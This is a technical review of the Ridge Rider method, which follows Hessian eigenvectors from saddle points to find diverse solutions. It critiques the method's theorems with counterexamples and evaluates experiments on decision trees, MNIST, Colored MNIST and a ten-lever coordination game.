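To find the eigenvectors at a branching point, Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest the power method or Lanczos iteration. The power method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by a matrix until the component with the largest absolute eigenvalue dominates. For the Hessian H, that eigenvalue may be positive. Lorraine and colleagues note that it is often simpler to use the matrix I − αH, where I is the identity matrix. For each eigenvalue λ of H, this matrix has an eigenvalue 1 − αλ, which is the growth factor of gradient descent in that direction near a saddle. When α is small, the largest of these corresponds to the most negative curvature. Lanczos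 iteration also multiplies repeatedly, but it combines all the products to estimate several eigenvectors, usually with fewer multiplications.

After each step along the ridge, the program updates the eigenvector e and eigenvalue λ by gradient descent on the error

E(e, λ) = |(1/λ)He/|e| − e/|e||².

The error is zero exactly when He = λe. The first guess for e is the old eigenvector, and the first guess for λ is the old eigenvalue plus eᵀ(H − H′)e, where H′ and H are the Hessians before and after the step. If the old pair was exact, this sum equals the new curvature along the old direction.

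The error is zero for every eigenvector of the Hessian paired with its own eigenvalue, so the program stays on the same ridge only because it starts from a good guess. Noise makes staying on the ridge harder, because the program draws a new batch of training examples at each step and the Hessian changes with the batch as well as with the parameters.

The pseudocode for image classification also drops most of the tree search. Its archive holds one entry. At each branching point, it draws a random rank and follows the eigenvector with that rank, and it can use the gradient to choose the downhill direction. Each run produces one route, so finding alternatives requires several runs.

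### Does each step reduce the loss?

The first theorem concerns two consecutive steps of the exact algorithm. Let Δ be the eigengap of the eigenvector e that the copy is following. Suppose that the cosine of the angle between e and the gradient is at least γ, a number between 0 and 1, and that the step length satisfies

α ≤ Δγ²/(16β).

Then two steps reduce the loss by at least γα times the length of the gradient.

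The theorem's statement defines β as an upper bound on the size of the Hessian, but the proof uses it as an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes. The proof also assumes that the curvature along e is negative. The statement omits this assumption, and the theorem is false without it. The loss ½x² + y² gives a counterexample at the point (0.01, 0), with e pointing along x. The curvatures are 1 and 2, so the gap is 1, and β is 2 under the first definition. With γ = 0.99, the theorem allows steps of 0.03. Two such steps move the copy to x = −0.05, where the loss is 25 times as high as at the start. Under the second definition, β can be zero because the Hessian is constant, so the theorem would allow steps of any length.

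When the curvature is negative, the theorem's limit on step size is reasonable but conservative. On the ride along y in the two-variable example, the gradient is parallel to the eigenvector, the gap starts at 1 and β is 3.6, so the limit is about 0.017. The ride used steps of 0.1, but the loss still fell throughout.

At the starting saddle, the gradient is zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that the loss falls. Parker-Holder and colleagues cover this case with a separate argument. After several short steps from a saddle, the gradient is approximately −α times the sum of λe over all the steps so far. (The paper omits the minus sign.) If every eigenvalue so far was negative and the current direction has positive overlap with all the earlier ones, the next step lowers the loss.

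*Goodhart's law, diversity and a series of seemingly unrelated toy problems* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2020) shortens this condition to positive overlap between the new ridge and the previous one. Positive overlap is not enough to prevent the path from gradually reversing. A path that turns 18 degrees the same way at every step has an overlap of about 0.95 with its previous direction, yet after ten steps it points opposite to its starting direction.

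A NeurIPS reviewer of Parker-Holder and colleagues' paper objected to the condition on γ. The reviewer doubted that the gradient would stay aligned with the eigenvectors in practice, since both keep changing and a large model has millions of eigenvectors. A short calculation supports part of this objection. The squared cosines between the gradient and all the eigenvectors add up to 1, so at any point at most 100 eigenvectors can have a cosine of 0.1 or more. In a model with a million parameters, the root-mean-square cosine is 0.001. Because the step limit contains γ², a cosine of 0.001 makes the limit a million times smaller than a cosine of 1 would.

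However, the theorem only requires each copy's gradient to align with that copy's own eigenvector, and a ride from a saddle builds up a gradient in that direction as it goes. The objection is strongest at later branching points. At (0, 0.6) in the two-variable example, the gradient points entirely along y, so its cosine with the x direction is zero and the theorem cannot apply. The ride along x still works because the curvature makes the loss fall.

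The researchers reply that one can measure γ at any point with Hessian-vector products and use it to set the step length. This makes it possible to check the condition, but it does not help when γ is so small that the copy hardly moves.

A tighter bound on how far the eigenvector turns would allow longer steps. The proof bounds the turn by the square root of 4βα/Δ. For short steps, the rate given by Greenbaum and colleagues bounds it by 2βα/Δ, which would raise the limit on step size to Δγ/(4β). For γ = 0.001, that allows steps 4,000 times as long.

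### Does the update find the right eigenvector?

The second theorem concerns the approximate version's update. Let m be the smaller of ¼ and the eigengap Δ, and suppose that the parameters move by at most m/β, where β limits how fast the Hessian changes. If gradient descent on the error E uses the learning rate m, the theorem states that after t updates the overlap with the correct eigenvector is at least

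1 − (1 − m/4)ᵗ.

This guarantees an overlap of 0.95 after 47 updates if the gap is at least ¼, and after about 1,200 if the gap is 0.01.

This theorem is also false as stated, because it identifies the correct eigenvector by its rank. For example, the loss −½x² − 0.4y² + x³/6 − ½xy² has β = 1, and its curvatures at the origin are −1 along x and −0.8 along y. The gap is 0.2, so the theorem allows a move of 0.2. But after a move of only 0.15 along x, the curvatures are −0.85 along x and −0.95 along y, so the most negative curvature is now along y.

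The x direction is still an exact eigenvector, so the gradient of the error with respect to e is zero and the update does not change the direction. Its overlap with the new most negative eigenvector therefore stays at zero, whereas the theorem guarantees at least 0.994 after 100 updates. Staying on x is right for the search, because the aim is to follow the same ridge. Limiting the move to m/(4β) would rule out such a swap, and a lemma in the paper's appendix uses a limit of this kind.

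The theorem's convergence rate is also too high when the gap is small. If e is written as a combination of the Hessian's eigenvectors with coefficients cⱼ, the error is the sum of cⱼ²(λⱼ/λ − 1)². When λ is correct, each update with learning rate m multiplies an unwanted component by about 1 − 2m(λⱼ/λ − 1)². For example, if the correct eigenvalue is −1 and its neighbour is −0.9, the gap is 0.1, and the shortfall of the overlap from 1 shrinks by only about 0.4% per update, compared with the theorem's 2.5%. Convergence is still exponential, but its speed depends on the square of the relative gap, so nearby ridges are harder to separate than the theorem implies.

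### What happens when eigenvalues repeat

Neither theorem gives a useful guarantee when the eigengap is zero. The first allows only steps of length zero, and the second guarantees only an overlap of zero or more. Greenbaum and colleagues also warn that their results do not generally hold for repeated eigenvalues. Ridge Rider deliberately starts at a symmetric point, where symmetry produces repeated eigenvalues, so the theory does not cover the first step along many of the directions that break the symmetry.

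In the three-parameter loss from the discussion of symmetry, for example, the same fingerprint can describe paths to different stationary points. At the origin, an eigenvector program may return any of the zero-sum directions as number 1. If it returns (1, −1, 0), the path leads to the stationary point that still has negative curvature. If it returns (1, 1, −2), the path can go straight to one of the best minima.

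Pacchiano and colleagues write that the search needs to explore only one eigenvector from each set with equal eigenvalues. This would be safe if all the directions in a set were mirror images of one another, but (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) are not. The shortcut does no harm in this example because a second branching from the first path leads to the same kind of minimum as the skipped direction. The proof that symmetry produces repeated eigenvalues does not show that the shortcut is harmless in general.

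Greenbaum and colleagues cite work that treats close eigenvalues as a group, along with the subspace their eigenvectors span. In the three-parameter example, the plane of zero-sum directions is separated from the remaining eigenvalue by a gap of 0.6, so a program could track the plane reliably at first. It would still need a rule for choosing directions within the plane. Ridge Rider leaves that choice to the eigenvector program.

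### Do different directions lead to different solutions?

Even if every step lowers the loss and every update finds the right eigenvector, two rides may end in the same place. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Parker-Holder and colleagues' paper tried random cubic loss functions of two variables and found that the paths sometimes diverged and sometimes converged, but could not prove a general result either way. In the two-variable ride, the routes that start along x and along y also end at the same four minima, even though their first directions are at right angles.

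The reviewer suspected that the variety of solutions might come just from starting several searches in different downhill directions, and that random directions might work as well as eigenvectors. The conference's summary of the reviews of Parker-Holder and colleagues' paper listed the method's novelty as a strength, but also listed as weaknesses the lack of a mathematical account of diversity and of a comparison with random directions at right angles to one another. In their reply, the researchers added experiments with random directions and with eigenvectors that stay fixed after the first step. They did not add a theorem on diversity, and wrote that they could not promise to find every solution in every setting.

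A third reviewer proposed blocking the few steepest directions and running gradient descent in the rest, instead of selecting an eigenvector to follow. In the two-variable example, blocking x and starting slightly off the origin leads to (0, 1), as following y does. The reviewer expected this to be more numerically stable, because estimating the n lowest eigenvectors and removing them is easier than finding the next one and following it.

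## What has it found in reinforcement learning and image classification?

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested Ridge Rider on decision trees, handwritten digits, coloured digits and a coordination game with levers. They defined distinct solutions differently for each task. In the trees, two solutions were distinct if they led the agent to different places. Solutions for plain digits differed in the order of learning, and those for coloured digits differed in whether the network read the shape or the colour. The trees give the clearest evidence that the search finds many distinct solutions to one problem.

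### Counting the rewarding ends of a tree

An agent starts at the top of a binary tree and chooses left or right at each node until it reaches a leaf, which gives a reward of either 10 or −1. The policy is a table with one parameter for each decision node. One tree in the paper has six decision nodes and seven leaves, three of which give a reward of 10. A policy that always reaches one of those three gets the highest possible return, so each counts as a separate solution. The score is the percentage of leaves with a reward of 10 that a method finds.

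A tree with two decision nodes shows how negative curvature can help. Going left at the first node ends the episode with a reward of 10. Going right leads to a second node, where one choice pays 10 and the other −1. Let p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) be the probability of going left at the first node, and q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ) the probability of the good choice at the second, where a and b are the two parameters. The expected return is

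J = 10 − 11(1 − p)(1 − q).

With a = b = 0, the agent chooses at random and its expected return is 7.25. Gradient descent on −J then raises a and b equally, so the agent ends up going left almost every time and misses the second rewarding end. Along (1, −1), the loss has no slope and its Hessian has an eigenvalue of about −0.69, so the loss falls both ways. Moving one way makes the agent go left, and moving the other way makes it go right and then pick the good end. The expected return rises steadily from 7.25 towards 10 in both cases. The balanced policy is not a saddle here, because the loss slopes along (1, 1).

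In the main test, Parker-Holder and colleagues generated 20 random trees at each of the depths 4, 6, 8 and 10. They ran the exact version of Ridge Rider breadth-first from the policy with the highest entropy, for at most 100,000 steps, and followed only the six most negative eigenvalues at each branching point. The three baselines, which had the same number of steps, were gradient descent from random starts, gradient descent from the balanced policy, and random unit directions from the balanced policy. Ridge Rider often found more than 90% of the rewarding ends. Gradient descent found at most 50% at any depth, and random directions did poorly.

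Gradient descent from the balanced policy was bound to lose, because with exact gradients every run is the same. The more meaningful comparison is with gradient descent from random starts, but that used a constant step of 0.1 while Ridge Rider adjusted its step length as it went. When Ridge Rider also used a constant step of 0.1, in an appendix experiment, it found fewer ends, and it found fewer still when each ride also kept its first direction throughout. Even this restricted version beat all three baselines. The comparison still favours Ridge Rider in one respect, because the methods took equal numbers of steps but each Ridge Rider step requires more computation, including finding all the eigenvectors of the Hessian.

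Another test, on trees of depth 12 with ten random seeds, compared the full method with two simpler ones. One kept each eigenvector fixed after the start of the ride. The other followed random unit vectors, reversed where necessary to improve the return. The fixed eigenvectors did nearly as well as the full method's updated ones, and the random vectors did much worse. So most of the benefit in these trees comes from choosing good directions at the branching points. Fixed directions also work in the two-node tree, where a straight line along (1, −1) leads all the way to either rewarding end even though the Hessian's eigenvectors turn along the route.

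### Sampled returns and deep reinforcement learning

The tree experiments use the exact expected return. In practice, an agent usually has to estimate it from episodes it has played, and estimates of second derivatives tend to be noisier than estimates of the return itself. Parker-Holder and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 samples for each estimate of the loss, on ten random trees per depth. They used Loaded DiCE, a method for estimating higher derivatives from sampled episodes, and compared the results with a standard actor-critic method, which trains a policy together with an estimate of the reward to expect from each state.

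Ridge Rider found clearly more rewarding ends in trees of depth 4 and 6. The researchers also mention gains on larger trees, but they call only the gains at the two smaller depths significant and describe the results as "only indicative" of performance at larger scale. The experiment shows that the method tolerates sampling noise, but the policy was still a small table, so the experiment doesn't test a neural network in a difficult environment.

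No published study up to December 2026 appears to have run Ridge Rider on a standard deep reinforcement learning benchmark, such as the simulated robots of MuJoCo. One possible reason is that Hessian estimates "can be extremely inaccurate in complex RL problems", as Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) remark in passing while surveying earlier methods in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*. Their own method doesn't use the Hessian. It trains one policy at a time, giving the ordinary reward only for episodes that earlier policies would have been unlikely to produce and rewarding novelty on the rest. They tested it on MuJoCo and also on a hard map of the game StarCraft II, where it found six visibly different winning strategies in six rounds.

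Some evidence suggests that curvature estimates in deep reinforcement learning are usable. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) compares Hessians estimated from a million state–action pairs with Hessians estimated from 2,048, the number that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, collects for one update by default. Even with the small sample, a considerable part of the gradient lay in the space spanned by the 100 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The objection of Zhou and colleagues therefore seems too sweeping. But Ridge Rider needs individual eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, which are harder to estimate than the space spanned by those 100.

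*Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that aims to train one policy better by balancing positive and negative curvature within a small space built from current and recent gradients. It doesn't branch to find different solutions.

The closest work to the missing experiment is *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026). It cites Ridge Rider, but its method starts from a trained network and follows flat directions. They applied the method to Ant-v3, a MuJoCo task in which a four-legged robot learns to run. After 19 steps, the robot's actions were far from those of the original policy, but its return stayed at the same level. Random parameter changes that altered the actions by the same amount reduced the return by more than half. Curvature estimated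 from samples can evidently guide a search on this benchmark. No one has yet tested whether negative curvature at a balanced starting policy would lead to different ways of running.

### Learning digits in a different order

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Parker-Holder and colleagues used it to test the approximate version of Ridge Rider on a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. By moving only along eigenvectors, the method trained the network to about 98% accuracy on both training and test images. They call this result respectable, but the method has no advantage for training a single classifier. Lorraine and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limited number of Hessian-vector products and reached 91% with the original method. They point out that ordinary gradient training easily fits all the training images. The experiment is useful because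 it shows that the method can follow a negative eigenvector in a network with about 100,000 parameters for long enough to learn the task.

Updating the eigenvector was essential here. When the researchers stopped the updates and kept everything else the same, none of the 2,000 random settings they tried got past 90% accuracy, which is no better than a linear classifier. Fixed eigenvectors had been almost as good as updated ones in the trees. The difference is plausible because a tabular policy can reach a rewarding end by pushing a few parameters steadily in one direction, while the useful directions in a neural network change as it learns, so a ride along a fixed eigenvector soon stops following the ridge. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) notes that the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors is fairly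 stable during training, but the individual eigenvectors can rotate within it or swap order.

The evidence of variety on MNIST comes from a second set of runs, which all used the same settings and initial network. The first eigenvector chosen affected which digits the network learned first. It learned 0 and 1 first with eigenvectors of the most negative curvature, 2 and 3 with those in the middle of the range, and 8 with those ranked below about thirtieth.

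Learning the digits in a different order is a weaker kind of difference than reaching a different end of a tree. Two networks that do so may still make the same predictions once trained, just as the two-variable routes that began along x and along y ended at the same minima. Parker-Holder and colleagues do not report how often the finished networks disagreed, whether they relied on different parts of the image, or whether some handled distorted images better than others. The experiment shows that the choice of eigenvector affects early training, but it gives no evidence that the search leads to different kinds of classifier.

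### Would random directions do as well?

The comparison the NeurIPS reviewers wanted requires random downhill directions at right angles to one another. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested random downhill directions in the depth-12 trees and on MNIST, but do not say that these directions were at right angles.

This omission could matter in a small tree, because two random directions in a space of six parameters typically have a cosine of about 0.4. Independent draws therefore overlap considerably and may lead to the same end, whereas a set at right angles would spread the search more evenly. The reviewers' request is therefore only partly met for trees. Still, gradient descent from random starts found at most half of the rewarding ends, and it is similar to another simple alternative, a random push followed by ordinary training. Together with the strong results for fixed eigenvectors, this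 supports the claim that the eigenvectors themselves are useful in trees.

On MNIST the comparison is much less informative. Networks that followed random downhill directions never got past 30% accuracy, which is too low to tell whether they would have found different solutions. This failure is largely due to the number of parameters, 101,770. With that many, a random direction, reversed if it points uphill, has an average cosine of about 0.0025 with the steepest descent direction, so a short step along it reduces the loss only about 1/400 as much as an equal step straight downhill. Making the random directions perpendicular to each other would change almost nothing, because in so many dimensions they are nearly perpendicular already.

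A fair test on MNIST would separate the effect of the chosen direction from the network's ability to train. One could push copies of the network away from the starting point, some along eigenvectors and some in random directions, train them all by gradient descent, and count how often the trained networks disagree. The calculation for gradient descent near a saddle predicts that the randomly pushed copies would mostly leave along the steepest eigenvector. Nobody appears to have checked this for the method on an image task.

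### Looking for a direction that two datasets share

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a task in which the easiest feature to learn is misleading. The label is 0 for digits from 0 to 4 and 1 for digits from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random. Each image is red or green. The colour matches the final label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test set.

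A network that uses only colour classifies 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images correctly. One that reads the digits perfectly and ignores colour gets 75% of both right. The digit solution is worse on the training data, unlike the ends of a tree, which are equally good. Branching on the ordinary loss would not be enough, because continuing downhill from the digit solution would lead to a network that also uses colour.

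Parker-Holder and colleagues look for an eigenvector that the loss has in common on both training sets, with the same negative eigenvalue. A simple model shows why this could favour the digit. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two numbers, x₁ for the digit group and x₂ for the colour, both equal to +1 or −1. Write the label y in the same way, and take a small network with the output

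f = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

and the loss ½(f − y)². If v, w₁ and w₂ are all zero, the gradient is zero. The only nonzero second derivatives are those that pair v with w₁ or w₂. The first is minus the average of x₁y, which is −0.5 for both training sets. The second is minus the average of x₂y, which is −0.6 for one set and −0.8 for the other. The table gives the resulting negative eigenvalues for networks that receive both inputs or just one of them.

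| Inputs the network receives | Curvature, first training set | Curvature, second training set | Same eigenvector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | −0.78 | −0.94 | No |
| Colour only | −0.6 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Digit only | −0.5 | −0.5 | Yes |

A network that receives both the digit and the colour has no direction shared between the two training sets, because the second set gives more weight to colour. A network that receives only the colour has a shared direction, but the curvature along it differs between the sets. Only the network that receives just the digit passes both parts of the test, with a shared direction and matching curvature along it.

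Real images do not come as two separate numbers, so the network has to learn features that make a shared eigenvector possible. The researchers divide the parameters into two groups. The first turns the image into features, and the second turns the features into an answer. They compute the Hessian only for the second group, once for each training set, and then repeat three operations:

1. Adjust a candidate vector e and the feature parameters together, so that e is close to an eigenvector of both Hessians, with negative and nearly equal curvature, while the prediction loss stays low.
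2. Adjust the feature parameters so that the two Hessians also agree along randomly chosen directions.
3. Move the second group of parameters one step along e.

The method performs the first two operations together, by gradient descent on a sum of two losses. The printed formula does not quite match its description, because with positive weights two of its terms favour positive curvature instead of negative, so a working version must use different signs or weights. Before the first step along e, the researchers run the same optimisation to find the starting point, and they draw a new network if the loss stays high.

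After nine steps along the shared direction, the method averaged 65.5% accuracy in training and 58.4% on the test set over 30 runs. The researchers compared it with ordinary training and with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same final classifier is best for every training set.

| Rule or method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85% | 10% |
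| Perfect digit reading | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Ridge Rider with a shared eigenvector | 65.5% | 58.4% |

The test result is well above chance, so the networks learned something about the digits. Parker-Holder and colleagues call it in line with methods that find the causal explanation, which is generous because the 95% interval for Ridge Rider ends at about 61%, while the interval for invariant risk minimisation starts at about 64%. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), an ordinary network that saw only greyscale images reached 73.0% on this test. Ridge Rider gets a little over a third of the way from chance to that score, and invariant risk minimisation gets about two thirds of the way. A network that ignored colour completely should do equally well in training and testing, apart from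 some memorising of individual images, so the drop of seven percentage points suggests that Ridge Rider's networks still used colour to some extent.

The experiment also involves no branching, since each run follows one direction to one solution. The feature training uses information about which training set each image belongs to, and it removes much of the dependence on colour. Parker-Holder and colleagues do not report a version that trains the features the same way but then trains the remaining parameters with gradient descent. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the ride itself contributes.

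### How much a Colored MNIST score depends on tuning

Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on how researchers choose their settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compares several methods under the same selection rules. With settings chosen using only held-out images from the training sets, ordinary training scored 10.0% on the reversed colours and invariant risk minimisation scored 10.1%. With settings chosen using images from the test set, they scored 30.0% and 65.2%. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) reports a similar spread for a newer method, which scored 28.0% on the reversed colours with selection on the training sets, 57.9% when each training set in turn was held out for validation, and 60.9% with selection on the test set.

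The original results for invariant risk minimisation came from the most favourable of these arrangements. According to Kamath and colleagues, its developers picked the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test sets. Ridge Rider's 58.4% may have benefited from similar selection, because the paper gives no rule for choosing the weights in the loss or for stopping after nine steps. The result shows that the method can reach a solution based largely on digits, but not that users without access to the reversed colours, the only ones who need the method in practice, would know which settings to keep.

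Kamath and colleagues also changed the noise in the task, so that the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time and the colour disagrees with it for 20% of the images in one training set and 25% in the other. In practice, invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training. In the idealised two-number version it did worse, with a test loss of 0.38 against 0.28, while a rule based on the digit alone had a loss of 0.18. The usual form of the method accepts some solutions that still depend on colour.

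The search for a shared eigenvector might also do poorly on this version. In the small model above, a network that receives both digit and colour has curvatures of −1.0 and −0.94 on the new training sets. The difference is 0.06, compared with 0.16 in the original task, so a method that penalises the difference would discourage the use of colour less strongly.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) explains why success on Colored MNIST may not carry over to other data. The misleading signal in Colored MNIST is simple, and its strength changes a lot between training sets, which helps any method that knows which set each image came from. Subtler signals spread over many features are harder to remove. The amount of data also matters. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST, ordinary training trailed a greyscale network by 13 percentage points with 500 examples and by only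 3 with 2,000.

Other researchers have since trained networks to disagree without using curvature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes DivDis, which trains several outputs of one network to fit the training labels but make different predictions on unlabelled images from new conditions. It then uses a few extra labels to choose which output to keep. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposes D-BAT, which trains networks one after another and pushes each new one to disagree with the earlier ones on such images. Both teams report solutions that avoid shortcuts that ordinary training relies on.

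The disagreement methods need unlabelled data in which the competing features predict different labels, such as images whose colour no longer matches the digit, whereas Ridge Rider's extension needs labelled data from two sources. The disagreement methods also work best when the alternative solutions fit the training labels about equally well. In Colored MNIST, switching from colour to digit lowers a network's training accuracy by 10 percentage points, so training to fit the labels would steer these methods away from the digit solution.

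## Can repeated curvature tell arbitrary conventions from ones strangers can share?

In zero-shot coordination, two agents that trained separately must cooperate the first time they meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, framed this as a choice for independent designers, who can agree on a learning rule in advance but must each apply it alone, without comparing the resulting strategies.

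The usual way to train a team is self-play, in which one training run controls all the players. Because the players learn together, they can settle on any convention. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that avoid a collision if both swerve left or both swerve right. Either convention works within a team, but robots from different training runs crash half the time. Researchers measure how well such players coordinate with cross-play, the average return when the players come from separate runs.

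Choosing left or right breaks a symmetry of the task. Symmetry also makes Hessian eigenvalues repeat, so Parker-Holder and colleagues expected to be able to identify arbitrary conventions from curvature without having to list the symmetries.

### A game with ten levers

They tested this on a harder version of a game from Hu and colleagues. Two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Seven levers pay 1, two pay 0.8 and one pays 0.6. The players can't use names or positions to tell levers apart, so levers with equal payoffs look the same to them.

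| Payoff of the lever | Number of levers | Payoff with a training partner | Expected payoff with a stranger who picks from the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1/7, or about 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lever with the lowest reward is the best choice with a stranger, because no other lever has the same reward. Agents trained to reach the highest self-play score would never choose it.

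### The curvature at the balanced policy

The paper does not report the eigenvalues for this game, but a separate calculation gives them. Let each player have a softmax policy with ten parameters, and write pᵢ for one player's probabilities and qᵢ for the other's. If lever i pays rᵢ, the expected return is

J = Σ rᵢpᵢqᵢ.

The slope of J along the first player's parameter i is pᵢ(rᵢqᵢ − J). All these slopes are zero only if rᵢqᵢ is the same for all levers, so the partner's probabilities must be proportional to 1/rᵢ. The stationary policy therefore pulls each lever that pays 1 with probability 0.090, each that pays 0.8 with probability 0.112, and the one that pays 0.6 with probability 0.149. The expected return is 0.0896.

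Every lever is equally good against such a partner, so the players can improve only by changing together. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) identifies a related instability in broad classes of games, where no player gains by deviating alone from a randomised optimum but several can gain by deviating jointly.

The Hessian of the loss has nine negative eigenvalues, nine positive ones and two zeros. The negative ones correspond to directions in which both players make the same change. They equal −J times the nonzero eigenvalues of diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of probabilities.

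| Rank | Eigenvalue | Effect of moving along the eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0127 | Favours the 0.6 lever over all the others |
| 2 | −0.0100 | Favours one 0.8 lever over the other |
| 3 | −0.0095 | Favours both 0.8 levers over the levers that pay 1 |
| 4 to 9 | −0.0080 | Favours some of the levers that pay 1 over the rest |

The steepest direction leads to the 0.6 lever and is the same in every run. Moving the opposite way lowers the probability of the 0.6 lever but keeps the equal levers equally likely, so the return stays below 0.4. Comparing self-play returns therefore selects the 0.6 lever. The sixfold eigenvalue has no preferred set of eigenvectors, so separate runs can start in different directions and end on different levers.

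The direction ranked second shows that a repeated eigenvalue is not a reliable test for an arbitrary convention. Its eigenvalue occurs only once, yet the choice between the two 0.8 levers is arbitrary. Opposite directions along the eigenvector lead to different levers with the same self-play score, and an eigenvector program may return either sign. A designer has to compare separate runs to reject this convention.

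### Choosing a fingerprint by cross-play

The rule that Parker-Holder and colleagues propose makes this comparison for every fingerprint, the list of eigenvector ranks that labels a route.

1. The designers agree in advance to explore the top F fingerprints.
2. Each designer runs every fingerprint several times, and in each run keeps the solution with the best self-play score.
3. For each fingerprint, the designer pairs the players from different runs and averages the returns.
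4. The designer uses a solution from the fingerprint with the highest average.

The experiment, repeated five times, used 25 runs per fingerprint. The highest average, 0.6, came from the fingerprint that leads to the 0.6 lever. Two designers who follow the rule would both use that lever, without telling the program which levers are interchangeable.

A collection of different solutions was useful in the decision trees, but here the only useful solution is the one that does not break symmetry. Branching supplies candidates, and cross-play then rejects those that depend on an arbitrary choice.

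The order of the reported ridges is puzzling. They are numbered 0 to 9, with the 0.6 lever at 0, the 0.8 levers at 2 and 6, and levers with a payoff of 1 at all the other numbers. At an exactly symmetric point, the six equal eigenvalues would be next to each other in the ranking, and only nine eigenvalues would be negative. The runs may have started slightly away from such a point, or the numbers may not be plain curvature ranks.

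The starting point can also change the order completely. Parker-Holder and colleagues look for a policy with a small gradient and high entropy. A small weight on entropy gives the stationary policy above, while a very large one gives a policy close to uniform. At the uniform policy, the negative eigenvalues are −0.0108 (repeated six times), −0.0078, −0.0068 and −0.0034. The levers with a reward of 1 now come first and the 0.6 lever last.

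The reversal does no harm if the designers explore all nine directions, because they choose by score, not rank. If they follow only the top six, as in the tree experiments, they never try the 0.6 lever. Moving towards that lever from the uniform policy also raises the loss at first, so a rule that stops a ride when the loss rises could end this one immediately.

### Nearly equal curvatures and noisy estimates

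The experiment used exact Hessians. If designers estimated them from played games, errors could reorder the eigenvalues. An error in the Hessian moves each eigenvalue by at most the size of the error, so two eigenvalues can change places only if the error is at least half the gap between them. For the second and third directions, half the gap is 0.0003, but the steepest direction can change rank only if the error is at least 0.0013, about a tenth of its curvature.

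These errors are small for a game in which the players match only about a tenth of the time. With a simple estimator that uses only how the two players' parameters interact, reducing the standard error to 0.0013 for the steepest curvature takes about 2,800 games, and reducing it to 0.0003 for the second direction takes about 50,000.

A slight difference in payoff is even harder to detect. If one of the seven best levers had a payoff of 1.01, it would be unique, and strangers should choose it. But its direction would have a curvature of −0.00797, compared with −0.00803 for the directions that separate the other six, and the same estimator would need about five million games to distinguish them. With fewer games, noise would mix the directions differently in each run, and the designers would probably reject a convention they could have shared.

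Noise can help when levers are interchangeable, because it makes separate runs choose different ones. If the runs were identical, the eigenvector program would return the same directions each time. All the runs could then choose the same lever and score 1 in cross-play, even though a stranger with different software might choose another. Randomly relabelling the levers before each run would prevent this, and it doesn't require knowing which levers are equivalent.

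The number of runs matters too. The pseudocode includes each run's score with itself in the average. With five runs, the chance that they all end up on the same 0.8 lever is 1 in 16, and that fingerprint would score 0.8 and beat the 0.6 lever. With 25 runs, the chance that this fingerprint beats the 0.6 lever is about 1 in 6,400.

### Other-Play uses the symmetries directly

If the designers know the symmetries, they don't need curvature to find the 0.6 lever. Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, which trains a policy to score well with a randomly relabelled copy of itself. It maximises the average of

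J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies and φ is a symmetry drawn at random. For the ten levers, relabelling turns a policy that always pulls one particular lever into a random choice within its class. The average returns are therefore 1/7, 0.4 and 0.6, as in the last column of the first table, and the best policy pulls the 0.6 lever. In the original game, where nine levers paid 1 and one paid 0.9, agents trained with Other-Play got 0.9 both in training and with strangers.

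Other-Play works with ordinary reinforcement learning, because each player can see a differently relabelled version of the game in every episode. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) uses a network that cannot break the supplied symmetries, and its players also choose the 0.9 lever. Both approaches need a correct list of symmetries.

Finding that list can be hard. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, showed that characterising a game's symmetries is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. Treutlein and colleagues note a similar result for the multi-step games used in this field. Ridge Rider avoids this computation but needs runs and curvature estimates instead.

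Knowing every symmetry doesn't always settle the choice. Treutlein and colleagues give an example with two levers and two rounds. A match scores 1, a mismatch scores −1, and each player sees the other's first choice. Under Other-Play, both players choose at random in the first round. If they match, both can repeat their choice or both can switch, and either plan has an expected return of 0.5. If one repeats and the other switches, the expected return is −0.5.

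Ridge Rider has the same difficulty. When a policy has separate parameters for each history and is initialized to choose at random, repeating and switching lie in opposite directions along the same eigenvector. They have the same fingerprint and self-play score. Other eigenvectors share this eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the program may mix its direction with theirs.

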